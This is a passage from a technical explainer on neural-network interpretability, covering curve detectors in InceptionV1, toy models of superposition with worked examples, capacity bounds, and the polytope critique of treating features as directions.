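The atlas gives less evidence about whether features are directions. Each cell is an average of whole activation vectors, which mix everything the layer detects at a position. The researchers could trace a smooth path across the atlas from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but they warned that they did not know what the path looks like in the original space of several hundred dimensions. It might be a straight line, as it would be if two features changed steadily in strength, or a curve. The atlas also leaves out anything the sampled photographs don't contain.

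### Curve detectors

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", that they correspond to directions, and that the weights between features form "circuits" that people can read as algorithms. They called these claims speculative. Their main evidence came from individual neurons. They found that they could understand the typical neuron in InceptionV1 if they studied it for long enough.

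Their best example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer, mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels and prefers a different orientation. The network was trained to name objects, with no explicit training to detect curves. Cammarata and colleagues spent months on these ten neurons because they knew many researchers doubted that neurons have such clear meanings.

Feature visualization produced curves for each of the neurons, even when the researchers also optimized the images to differ from one another. This makes a second, equally strong trigger unlikely, but a neuron might still respond weakly to other things. To check, the researchers examined one neuron, number 379, which is active in about 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves in a clearly different orientation,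 and patches without a curve. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But most activations are weak, and many of these came from patches in which Cammarata saw no curve.

How much this matters depends on how one weighs weak activations. The researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. For example, if a neuron outputs 10 in 9% of cases and 100 in 1% of cases, the weak activations contribute 0.9 to its average output and the strong ones 1.0. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of neuron 379. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. As evidence, they visualized which parts of the patches had activated the neuron, and found faint curves in many patches that Cammarata had labelled as having none. Their explanation is plausible, but this evidence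 relies on the same kind of synthetic picture that Geirhos and colleagues later criticized. The 55% alone would not rule out the neuron having a second, weaker function.

Drawn curves gave a cleaner test, because the researchers could vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs. The neurons tolerated a wide range of radii and mostly ignored colour and brightness. They responded only partially to straight edges, and their response to an angle grew as the researchers rounded it into a curve. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the circle of orientations. Other neurons, which each detect curves in two orientations, help to fill these gaps.

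Barely visible changes in the orientation or radius of a drawn curve sometimes shifted a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. Curve detectors are therefore less reliable than their name suggests, though their responses follow the expected pattern overall.

These results support the claim that features are directions, but only when the direction is a neuron axis. Orientation changes continuously, but the network has a limited number of neurons to cover it, which is one reason researchers studying curved features returned to the curve detectors in 2026.

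### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

Besides testing what goes into a neuron and what comes out, the researchers could trace the curve detectors' connections back to the pixels, because these detectors are in an early layer. Each curve detector takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Two such neurons are connected by a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when both neurons prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights in this grid are arranged in a curve. The later neuron becomes active when the earlier one responds to small pieces of curve at successive points along a longer curve. In the next layer, detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes take input from the curve detectors in the way one would expect.

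*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) summarizes how the researchers traced the way the network builds curve detectors from simpler neurons. They sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families and worked out which families feed into which. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which detect edges at a certain angle. These feed into rough line detectors, which feed into better line detectors and early curve detectors. Those then feed into the final curve detectors. Neurons within a family do nearly the same thing at different angles, so understanding one is largely enough to understand the others.

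Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then tested this explanation by building the circuit themselves. They wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers of a blank network according to their account of the algorithm, with no training. When they showed both networks the same drawn curves, the handmade curve detectors responded approximately like those in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations.

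The circuit has around 50,000 weights, according to Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field. Nanda writes that the researchers could insert their hand-coded neurons into the network and "(mostly)" recover its original performance, but gives no figure. The match on drawn curves is a narrower result, since the drawings vary in only a few ways, and the hand-coded neurons were less robust to colour and texture than the originals. Nanda's open problems include adding colour and measuring how much performance can be recovered.

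Even so, this is the strongest evidence from these years that a description in terms of features can be nearly complete. The 2013 work on random directions had shown that a wrong account of a neuron can seem right when checked against the images that activate it most, but a wrong account of hundreds of neurons is much less likely to produce a working replacement. Rabiza likewise takes the resemblance as a sign that the researchers had divided up this part of the network correctly. The result does not prove that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, because different weights can produce similar responses, and Olah and colleagues noted many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

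The same approach works less well for polysemantic neurons, such as the cat-and-car neuron from 2017. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features, and the weight alone is not enough to determine which of these the network uses. Olah and colleagues already suspected that superposition causes such neurons.

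## 2022: more directions than dimensions

A layer with d neurons can have at most d perpendicular directions. In superposition, where a layer encodes more features than that, some directions must overlap, which causes interference. The researchers who suspected in 2020 that superposition explains polysemantic neurons could not test this directly, because nobody has a full list of the features in a network like InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

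Researchers had reason to expect the directions of different features to overlap. A language model can store facts about people with only a modest public presence, and there are presumably more such people than the model has neurons. Most features are also sparse, meaning they are rarely active. Most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head, and most words don't refer to Martin Luther King. Overlap between two features' directions matters less if the features are rarely active together. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space also grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of them.

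### A network with known features

The input to the toy model is a list x of n feature strengths. (Here x stands for the features and h for the activation vector.) Each strength is 0 with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter activation vector h = Wx, with m entries, and then estimates the original list from it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

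Column i of W is the direction of feature i, scaled by some length. Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, so multiplying h by it reads h along every feature's direction at once. The bias b shifts each reading up or down before it passes through ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

added up over all features and inputs. The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which the researchers fix in advance. An error of 0.5 costs 0.25 if the importance is 1, and 0.025 if it is 0.1.

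Without the ReLU, the trained network always gives the m most important features perpendicular directions and leaves out the rest, no matter how rare the features are. With the ReLU, the result depends on how rare they are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. In a larger network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features were the first to overlap as features became rarer.

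The loss explains why ReLU matters so much. If only feature i is active, with strength 1, the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

where the sum covers all the other features j. The first part shrinks when the network represents feature i well. The second part is the cost of interference. Without ReLU and bias it would be Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)², so any overlap would cost something. With ReLU, overlap costs nothing if the product is negative, which is the case when two directions are more than 90 degrees apart.

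The smallest example has two features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes it for features that are either 0 or 1. The first feature has direction 1 and the second −1, so h = x₁ − x₂, and the features are read as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). These readings are correct unless both features are active, when h and both readings are 0. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2p². Using the dimension only for the first feature and always reading the second as 0 gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better for p = 0.1 (0.02 against 0.1) and worse for p = 0.6 (0.72 against 0.6).

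The two losses cross at p = 0.5, so the better arrangement switches abruptly there, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They also found phase changes in trained networks when they varied how rare the features were and how important the second was relative to the first. Depending on these settings, the second feature got no direction, shared the dimension with the first, or had it to itself.

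"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes a network trained with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The features formed small groups, each in a subspace perpendicular to the others. Within each group, the features were arranged in a regular shape, such as an opposite pair, triangle, tetrahedron or pentagon. The three features in a triangle share two dimensions, so each gets two thirds of a dimension. Each feature in a pair gets half a dimension, and each feature in a pentagon gets two fifths.

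Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were "too elegant to be true" and at least partly a quirk of their model. Later evidence supports their caution. Shi and colleagues note that a related toy model with a quadratic objective, from Scherlis and colleagues (2022), can form one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU model produces small shapes. The evidence for superposition itself is stronger. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results before publication, although the Redwood group found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other nonlinear functions.

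### Three features at 120 degrees

The triangle is small enough to work through by hand. Three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another are

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

and the product of any two of them is −0.5. With the bias at zero and every active feature at strength 1, the readings are:

| Active features | Activation vector | Readings without ReLU | Readings with ReLU |
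|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one active feature, ReLU removes both false signals and the result is exact, whatever the feature's strength. With two equally strong features, the network still identifies the right ones but reads each at half its strength. If their strengths are unequal, the weaker one can disappear. For strengths of 1 and 0.4, the readings are 0.8 and −0.1, and ReLU turns the second into 0. With all three equally active, the directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as for an empty input, so no readout can distinguish the two.

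Without ReLU, and with the bias at zero, the triangle is no better than keeping two features at right angles and leaving out the third. For three inputs, each with a different feature active, the triangle's squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 per input, or 1.5 in total. Keeping only two features gives a total of 1. Shortening the triangle's three directions can reduce its total to 1, but no lower. With ReLU, the triangle has a total error of 0 at its original lengths.

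Some interference is positive. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active. A bias of −0.31 removes this false signal, but it also lowers the reading of the active feature from 1 to 0.69. The trained networks partly compensate by making the directions longer.

The encoding is linear in all these examples, but projecting onto a feature's direction does not reliably recover its strength. Even with a ReLU, projection works well only while few features are active. For the two opposite features in one dimension, Shi and colleagues show that the ReLU readings become almost perfect as the features get rarer, while the best linear reading never explains more than half of a feature's variance. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a feature from activation vectors.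 If a probe performs badly, the activations may still contain the feature in a form that a nonlinear method could recover.

Interference can also be useful if features tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes networks in which correlated features have overlapping directions, so the signal from one helps the network read the other correctly. Some of this superposition can be read without a ReLU. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that always occurred together tended to have perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there were too few dimensions. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

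### Why neurons respond to several things

If there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls an application of the pigeonhole principle. The argument is not enough to predict which neurons will be mixed, or how strongly.

The toy model above can't settle this either, because h has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave h one by applying ReLU to it as well. They trained such networks with ten features and five neurons. When the features were common, each neuron encoded a single feature. When they were rarer, the three most important features still had their own neurons, while the next three shared the other two. When they were very rare, each feature was encoded by a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

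The extra ReLU only hinders this network, since copying a list of numbers doesn't require it. Elhage and colleagues then chose a task that does require a ReLU, computing the absolute value of every feature, with strengths between −1 and 1. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but they gave the network only 40 neurons for 100 features. Each neuron served one feature when features were common, but many when features were active 0.1% of the time.

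In between, clean and mixed neurons existed side by side, as they do in InceptionV1. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. The main feature would cause almost all of their strongest activations, while their weak activations would come from a mixture of features. Anyone who looked only at the images that most strongly activate such a neuron would mistake it for a clean detector.

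The researchers traced how some shared neurons work in a smaller network. In a simplified version, one neuron has input weights of 2 and −0.5 for two features, and output weights of 0.5 and 2. If the first feature has strength 1, the neuron outputs 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first feature's output but a false 4 to the second's. If the second feature has strength −1, the neuron outputs 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to the second feature's output and a false 0.25 to the first's. Almost all the interference therefore runs from the first feature to the second. Another neuron cancels the false 4 by pushing the second feature's output below zero, which the final ReLU turns into zero.

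The toy models also fit what researchers had seen in real networks. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers, whose features are more specific and therefore probably rarer. But this agreement is indirect evidence, and there are other ways to get a polysemantic neuron:

- A network might encode two features in perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, although there is no interference and no shortage of dimensions.
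- Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons for every feature. The random starting weights can push two features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there.
- Bereska and Gavves discuss redundancy that results from noise in training.
- *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs may share a word form. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks might only detect the word "bank".

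Shi and colleagues write that nobody has measured how much each cause of polysemanticity contributes in a trained model, so a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. Showing superposition requires finding the directions of more recoverable features than the layer has dimensions. Researchers later tried to do this with sparse autoencoders.

### How many features fit

The toy models show that a layer can encode more features than it has neurons, but not how many more. Garg and colleagues proved bounds on the number of neurons, d, that a layer needs to encode m features under a strict accuracy requirement. At most k features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. The vector that reads a feature may again differ from the direction that encodes it. The reading must be within a fixed error ε of the true strength for every feature and every possible combination of up to k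 active features.

Ignoring constant factors that depend on ε, they found that

- k² log m neurons are enough, and
- (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons are necessary, as long as k is small compared with m.

If the reading may be nonlinear, classical results from a field called compressed sensing show that k log(m/k) neurons are enough.

The first bound follows from adding up the interference. If any two directions have a dot product of at most μ, then k active features can cause a false signal of up to kμ, which must stay below ε, so μ must be at most ε/k. Vectors with entries of equal size and random sign achieve this with around (log m)/μ² neurons, which gives the factor k². With the constants from the proof, about 5,500 neurons are enough for a million features with five active at a time and an error below 0.5. Doubling the features to two million adds fewer than 300 neurons, while doubling the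 active features to ten quadruples the number of neurons needed, to about 22,000.

The second bound is harder to prove because features can still be readable when their encoding directions overlap. Garg and colleagues construct examples in which all the encoding directions are almost parallel, but reading works because each reading vector is almost perpendicular to every other feature's encoding direction. (If all these vectors have a length close to 1, such cases are impossible and the encoding directions must be almost perpendicular to each other.) The proof therefore uses a table of how strongly each reading vector responds to each feature. The table's diagonal values must be near 1, but its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed d. If d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. At least one reading vector therefore responds to 2k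 other features, and at least k of these responses have the same sign. Activating those k features pushes the error above ε.

The gap between linear and nonlinear reading therefore grows almost in proportion to k. Nonlinear methods do better because they can use the fact that few features are active. One standard method considers every list of strengths that would produce the observed activation vector and picks the one with the smallest total size. In the triangle, the vector (0.5, 0.87) could come from strengths (1, 1, 0), (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) or infinitely many others. If strengths can't be negative, the smallest is (1, 1, 0), which is exactly right, whereas ReLU gave (0.5, 0.5, 0). But this method requires solving an optimization problem, which a single neuron in the next layer can't do.

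Garg and colleagues also prove that, for features that are either on or off, adding a bias and a ReLU to the reading does not substantially lower the number of neurons needed. Their theorem requires correct readings for every combination of features, including those in which the false signals are all positive, and ReLU removes only negative ones. This is compatible with the triangle, where ReLU was decisive, because training a toy model reduces the average error, and when features are rare, most inputs have at most one active.

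How much the worst case matters in practice is debatable. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, assumes that feature directions are random and that the active features are chosen independently of them. The false signals then have random signs and mostly cancel, so around k log m neurons are enough for linear reading with high probability. For a million features, ten active ones and an error of 0.5, Vompa's formula gives about 1,500 neurons for a 99% success rate if there is no other noise, compared with 22,000 for the guarantee that covers every combination. Vompa argues that networks usually operate under these easier conditions. But training does not choose directions at random, and features that often occur together may have related directions. Their false signals might then add up instead of cancelling, or they might help, as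 in the networks with correlated features.

### Storing features and computing with them

These bounds concern what a layer can store. Garg and colleagues point out that they don't show how several layers work together. Even if a layer stores an exponential number of features, the next layer can read only as many of them as it has neurons. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "a French text about cats" from "French" and "cats".

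Computing takes many more neurons than storing. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing m′ such combinations takes at least around √(m′ log m′) neurons for a broad class of problems, while representing them can take as few as log m′. Ignoring constant factors, a million combinations would take about 4,500 neurons to compute and 20 to represent. The bound applies to network designs that must handle any task from a large family, and Shi and colleagues stress that a network built for one particular task might need fewer.

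*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a construction in which one layer computes far more pairwise combinations of features than it has neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random selection of features and has a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two of its features are active. The average activation of the neurons connected to two particular features indicates whether both are active. Other features can trigger the same neurons, but this is rare if few features are active. The construction shows what is possible in principle for very large networks. The network size in the proof includes a factor that is already about 25 billion for a million features.

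It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) re-examined a network with 50 neurons that had seemed to compute ReLU separately for 100 features. They found that its advantage came from an unintended linear mixture of features in the task, and disappeared when the mixture was removed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the clean task. With the usual squared error, it learned to compute ReLU for only half of the features. When they raised the error to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more, it learned all 100, using five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for ten to twelve features. Shi and colleagues, who review both experiments, conclude that the solution depends on the loss as well as the task. Black and colleagues had raised a more basic objection to describing such computation with fixed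 directions in 2022, the year of the first toy models. They argued that the nonlinear steps act differently on each combination of features.

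## 2022: why nonlinear layers break global directions

The formula x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … describes the activation vector at one layer, but explaining what a network does also requires knowing what the later layers do with that vector. If those layers were linear, each direction would have a fixed effect on the output, regardless of its strength or the other terms in the sum. Black and colleagues argued that this does not hold with ReLU, so a direction may have a fixed effect only within a limited region of activation space. They proposed including these regions, called polytopes, in the description.

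### How neurons divide activation space

A ReLU neuron divides its input space in two along a flat boundary, and it is on for inputs on one side and off for inputs on the other. A layer with many neurons makes many cuts, and the pieces between the cuts are the polytopes. They have flat sides and no dents, and some extend to infinity. All inputs in the same polytope turn on the same neurons.

A small example has two inputs, p and q, and two neurons:

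A = ReLU(p + q − 2) and B = ReLU(p − q).

The boundary of A is the line p + q = 2, and the boundary of B is the line p = q. They cross at (1, 1) and divide the plane into four polytopes. Suppose the next layer computes A + 2B. Once one knows which neurons are on, ReLU drops out of the calculation:

| Neurons on | Code | Polytope | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11 | p + q > 2 and p > q | 3p − q − 2 |
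| Only A | 10 | p + q > 2 and p < q | p + q − 2 |
| Only B | 01 | p + q < 2 and p > q | 2p − 2q |
| Neither | 00 | p + q < 2 and p < q | 0 |

For the input (3, 1), A and B are both 2, so the output is 2 + 4 = 6. The formula in the top row gives the same result, 9 − 1 − 2 = 6.

The same works for layers of any size. Two layers with a ReLU between them compute

y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Let D be a matrix that has a 1 on its diagonal for every neuron that is on, and zeros everywhere else. Within one polytope, multiplying by D does exactly what ReLU does, so

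y = W₂DW₁x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂).

This is a single affine map. The network as a whole isn't affine, because D changes from one polytope to the next.

Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) work through a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*. For a given on/off pattern, they set the rows of the "off" neurons to zero and multiply out the rest. This gives one matrix and one constant vector, valid in the polytope where six inequalities hold, one for each neuron. They also note that the matrix is the network's gradient at any point in that polytope. The gradients in TCAV and in the attribution method of 2018 therefore describe the network only in the polytope that contains the image, and can differ in neighboring ones.

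In deeper networks, the boundaries bend. Suppose a third neuron takes A and B as inputs and computes C = ReLU(A + 2B − 2). Where A and B are both on, the boundary of C is the line 3p − q = 4. It bends at (2, 2), where it meets the boundary of B, to follow p + q = 4, and at (1.5, 0.5), where it meets the boundary of A, to follow p − q = 1. It never enters the polytope 00, because C is always off there. The trading firm Jane Street has published drawings of a trained network in which the boundaries from later layers bend in this way.

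Jane Street also illustrates how many polytopes there can be. Eight neurons have 2⁸ = 256 on/off patterns, but eight straight lines divide a plane into at most 37 pieces, so at least 219 of the patterns never occur. Real activation spaces have far more than two dimensions, which removes most of this restriction. If a layer has no more neurons than inputs, every pattern can usually occur.

### Spline codes and neighbouring polytopes

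Black and colleagues call the string of ones and zeros a spline code. It shows which neurons are on in a chosen layer and some of the layers after it. The code identifies a polytope in the first of these layers and also describes a pathway, because it lists the neurons that carry the signal onward. Including more layers makes the codes longer and the polytopes smaller.

In approximation theory, a spline is a function made of simple pieces. A ReLU neuron computes the larger of two affine functions, since ReLU(w · x + b) = max(0, w · x + b). Balestriero and Baraniuk used this in 2018 to describe entire layers as "max-affine spline operators". Black and colleagues trace the geometry back to Nair and Hinton, who observed in 2010 that N such neurons can create 2ᴺ regions, each with its own linear model. Pascanu and colleagues analysed the number of regions in 2014, and Srivastava and colleagues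 clustered the codes of a small digit classifier in 2015. Researchers trying to interpret networks, especially language models, had mostly ignored this work.

Many language models use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, so their neurons have no sharp boundary between on and off. The mathematics extends to these models if each digit of the code becomes a probability between 0 and 1 and the local map becomes a weighted mixture of affine maps. Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text. It multiplies activations by one another, so Black and colleagues left open how to treat it.

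Neighbouring polytopes apply similar maps. In the earlier example, crossing from polytope 11 to polytope 10 turns off neuron B. This changes the coefficients of p and q from (3, −1) to (1, 1), a difference of (2, −2), which is B's output weight, 2, times its input weights, (1, −1). Crossing any single boundary changes the local matrix only by one neuron's contribution, which is small unless the weights along its path are unusually large. The output doesn't jump at the boundary either, because the neuron that switches outputs zero there.

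Codes that differ in only a few digits are therefore likely to have similar maps. A network can treat two inputs alike by placing them in nearby polytopes. Black and colleagues suggested that a feature might be such a group of nearby polytopes. They meant this to amend the directions view. Vectors in nearby polytopes usually point in similar directions, and within a single polytope the two views are identical.

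### Stretching a direction

Suppose a layer encodes a feature along one direction with strength h, and no other feature is active. Two neurons in the next layer compute ReLU(2h − 1) and ReLU(h − 3):

| Strength h | ReLU(2h − 1) | ReLU(h − 3) | Angle from the first neuron's axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 8° |
| 10 | 19 | 7 | 20° |

The direction in the earlier layer is the same in all three rows, but the direction in the next layer changes. This change can activate neurons in later layers. For example, if y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs, a neuron that computes ReLU(y₂ − y₁/4) outputs 0 at strengths 1 and 4, but 2.25 at strength 10. The length of a direction can therefore affect which neurons respond, as well as how strongly they respond.

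Biases alone rotate the output as h grows. Without ReLU, the two neurons would output (2h − 1, h − 3), and subtracting the fixed vector (−1, −3) would correct the rotation by leaving (2h, h), which always points the same way. With ReLU, this correction works only above h = 3. Between h = 0.5 and h = 3, the output is (2h − 1, 0), so an extra unit of h adds (2, 0) instead of (2, 1). Inside a polytope, an extra unit of the feature always has the same effect, even though the direction of the output can change.

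Black and colleagues observed the same problem in InceptionV1. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the model's classification changed from "cougar" to "cheetah". They concluded that a direction represents the right feature only within a certain range, which they called a "distribution of validity", and that the directions view does not specify this range. Some readers objected that it is unfair to stretch activations far beyond their normal values. The researchers agreed, and replied that this limit was one of their main reasons for studying polytopes.

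The seriousness of the problem depends on the range of h that ordinary inputs produce. If h stays between 1 and 2.5, the second neuron never turns on and the direction has a constant effect. If h ranges from 1 to 10, the direction's effect changes as part of the network's normal operation. A researcher who alters a model's behaviour by adding a large multiple of a direction can also push activations outside their normal range without noticing.

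### The same direction in different company

Without biases, stretching an activation vector doesn't change the direction of later activation vectors. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so multiplying a layer's activation vector by c multiplies every later activation by c. For the three strengths in the table, neurons that compute ReLU(2h) and ReLU(h) give (2, 1), (8, 4) and (20, 10), which all point in the same direction. In a classifier without biases, stretching would multiply all the scores by the same factor, so the top label would never change.

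A ReLU network without biases is still nonlinear. Suppose a layer encodes two features with strengths a and b along perpendicular directions, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a − b). Doubling both a and b doubles the output, as expected without biases, but the effect of changing a alone depends on b. Raising a from 0 to 2 raises the output by 2 if b is 0, by 1 if b is 1, and not at all if b is 2 or more.

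A direction's effect can even reverse between polytopes. The small network that detects whether exactly one of two pixels is bright also has no biases, and computes ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p). Brightening p raises the output from 0 to 1 if q is dark, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if q is bright. The direction of p has a clear effect in each of the two polytopes, but the average over both cases is zero.

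Networks that use superposition rely on this kind of dependence to suppress interference. Black and colleagues give the example of one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron can detect cars by turning on only when both are active. If their outputs are r and s, the later neuron might compute ReLU(r + s − 1). A cat ear produces r = 1 and s = 0, which gives 0, while a car wheel produces r = s = 1, which gives 1. The threshold that blocks the false signal from the cat ear also makes the effect of r depend on s.

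### Which claims this damages

These examples are consistent with the claims that features add within a layer and that projection recovers their strengths. In the ReLU(a − b) example, the activation vector is a times one direction plus b times another, and projecting it onto those two directions gives exactly a and b.

If a direction's meaning includes what later layers do with it, these examples do contradict the assumption that the meaning stays the same at every strength and whatever other features are present. In the stretching example, the meaning changes with strength, but only if the network has biases. In the ReLU(a − b) and two-pixel examples, it changes with the other features present, whether or not the network has biases. In the terms of Lee and colleagues, a network can form a representation linearly and use it nonlinearly.

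When two features are active together, their effect on the next layer may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, ReLU(a − b) is 1 when a = 2 and b = 1. It is 2 when a = 2 and b = 0, and 0 when a = 0 and b = 1, so the separate effects add up to 2.

The local affine map makes the difference between local and global validity precise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, moving one unit along a direction d changes the output by

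W₂DW₁d.

In this sense every direction is locally valid, because D is constant within a polytope. To be globally valid, a direction must have about the same effect for every D that occurs with normal inputs. Black and colleagues allow for this possibility, writing that all or most pathways through a network might share some linear features. They also accept that some directions have a clear meaning, and cite the hand-built curve circuits as a success of the directions view. Their argument shows that researchers can't assume global validity, but it doesn't establish how often directions lack it.

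### Reading directions again after each nonlinearity

One reply is that we shouldn't expect a direction to pass through a nonlinear layer unchanged. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda describes features as the building blocks of a model, which uses its weights and nonlinearities to compute later features from earlier ones. On this view, researchers can look for meaningful directions again after each nonlinearity.

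Reading the next layer this way resolves the problem in the stretching example. Suppose h measures how hot the weather in a text is. The neuron computing ReLU(2h − 1) might then represent "warm", and the one computing ReLU(h − 3) "very hot". The vector (19, 7) means both features are present. The direction for heat still represents heat in the earlier layer, and the two new directions have their own meanings. Similarly, ReLU(a − b) is a new feature that measures how far a exceeds b.

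This is a good answer to the objection that nonlinearities make directions meaningless, but it does not explain how one layer's features determine the next layer's. In a linear network, a fixed table of weights between features would be enough. With ReLU, we also need to know which neurons are on, which depends on all the active features together.

Black and colleagues therefore doubted that a complete list of feature directions would be enough to understand a network with superposition, although they considered finding one a crucial step. Each combination of active features interferes differently, so it is hard to predict which neurons will cross their thresholds without calculating the interference. If 5 out of 1,000 features are active, there are about 8 trillion possible combinations.

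This number may overstate the problem, because many combinations turn on the same neurons, and many of the neurons that do switch have little effect on the output. Black and colleagues expected the interactions to have a structure that researchers might be able to understand. They also conceded that researchers might predict the network's behaviour without polytopes if interference is negligible for normal inputs. The hand-built curve detectors show that people can sometimes work out how one layer's features produce the next layer's.

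Every ReLU network has polytopes, even an untrained one with random weights, so we can't tell from the geometry alone how often polytopes are needed. To show that they are useful units of meaning, we have to find a relationship between a trained network's polytopes and the content of its inputs.

### What normalization removes

Another reply applies to transformers, which usually normalize the activation vector before each layer uses it. GPT-2, an early language model, does this with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. (LayerNorm also applies a fixed rescaling and shift, which can be treated as part of the next affine map.) For the vector (1, 1, 3, 3), the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the result is (−1, −1, 1, 1). The vector (3, 3, 9, 9) is three times as long and gives the same result.

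LayerNorm maps all positive multiples of a vector to the same point, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If only one feature is active, the next layer receives the same input whether the feature's strength is 1 or 10, so scaling the feature can't move the activation into another polytope of that layer. In the forum discussion of the paper, Sharkey, one of its two lead authors, agreed that normalization might well favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes. But he pointed out that each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to account for the nonlinearities somewhere.

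The protection is weaker when several features are active, because LayerNorm removes only the overall scale. If two features have perpendicular directions whose entries average zero, LayerNorm divides both strengths by the length of the whole vector, apart from a constant factor. When the first feature is active alone with a strength of 3, its strength becomes 1. When the second is also active with a strength of 4, the vector has length 5, so the strengths become 0.6 and 0.8. The first feature's reading therefore falls from 1 to 0.6, although its strength before LayerNorm is still 3.

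Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(2r − 1), where r is the normalized strength of the original feature. If the feature is alone, r is always 1 and so is the output. If the other feature has strength 4, the output depends on the original strength again:

| Original strength | Normalized strength r | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Even when the residual stream contains only one feature, normalization removes the effect of its strength for only one layer. In GPT-2, each layer reads a normalized copy of the stream but adds its output to the stream itself. Suppose the stream contains only a feature of strength 3, and a layer responds by adding a new feature of strength 4. If the original strength is 6 instead, the layer receives the same normalized input and still adds 4. The next layer then receives the two features in a ratio of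 6 to 4 instead of 3 to 4, so the original feature's strength has changed the direction of the vector.

Normalization also creates a difficulty because the length of the vector depends on every active feature, so a change to one feature slightly alters how all later layers read the others. Researchers often treat the length as a constant. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a post from Conjecture, the company where Black and colleagues worked, argues that neither directions nor polytopes help much in understanding what normalization does to a network's representations.

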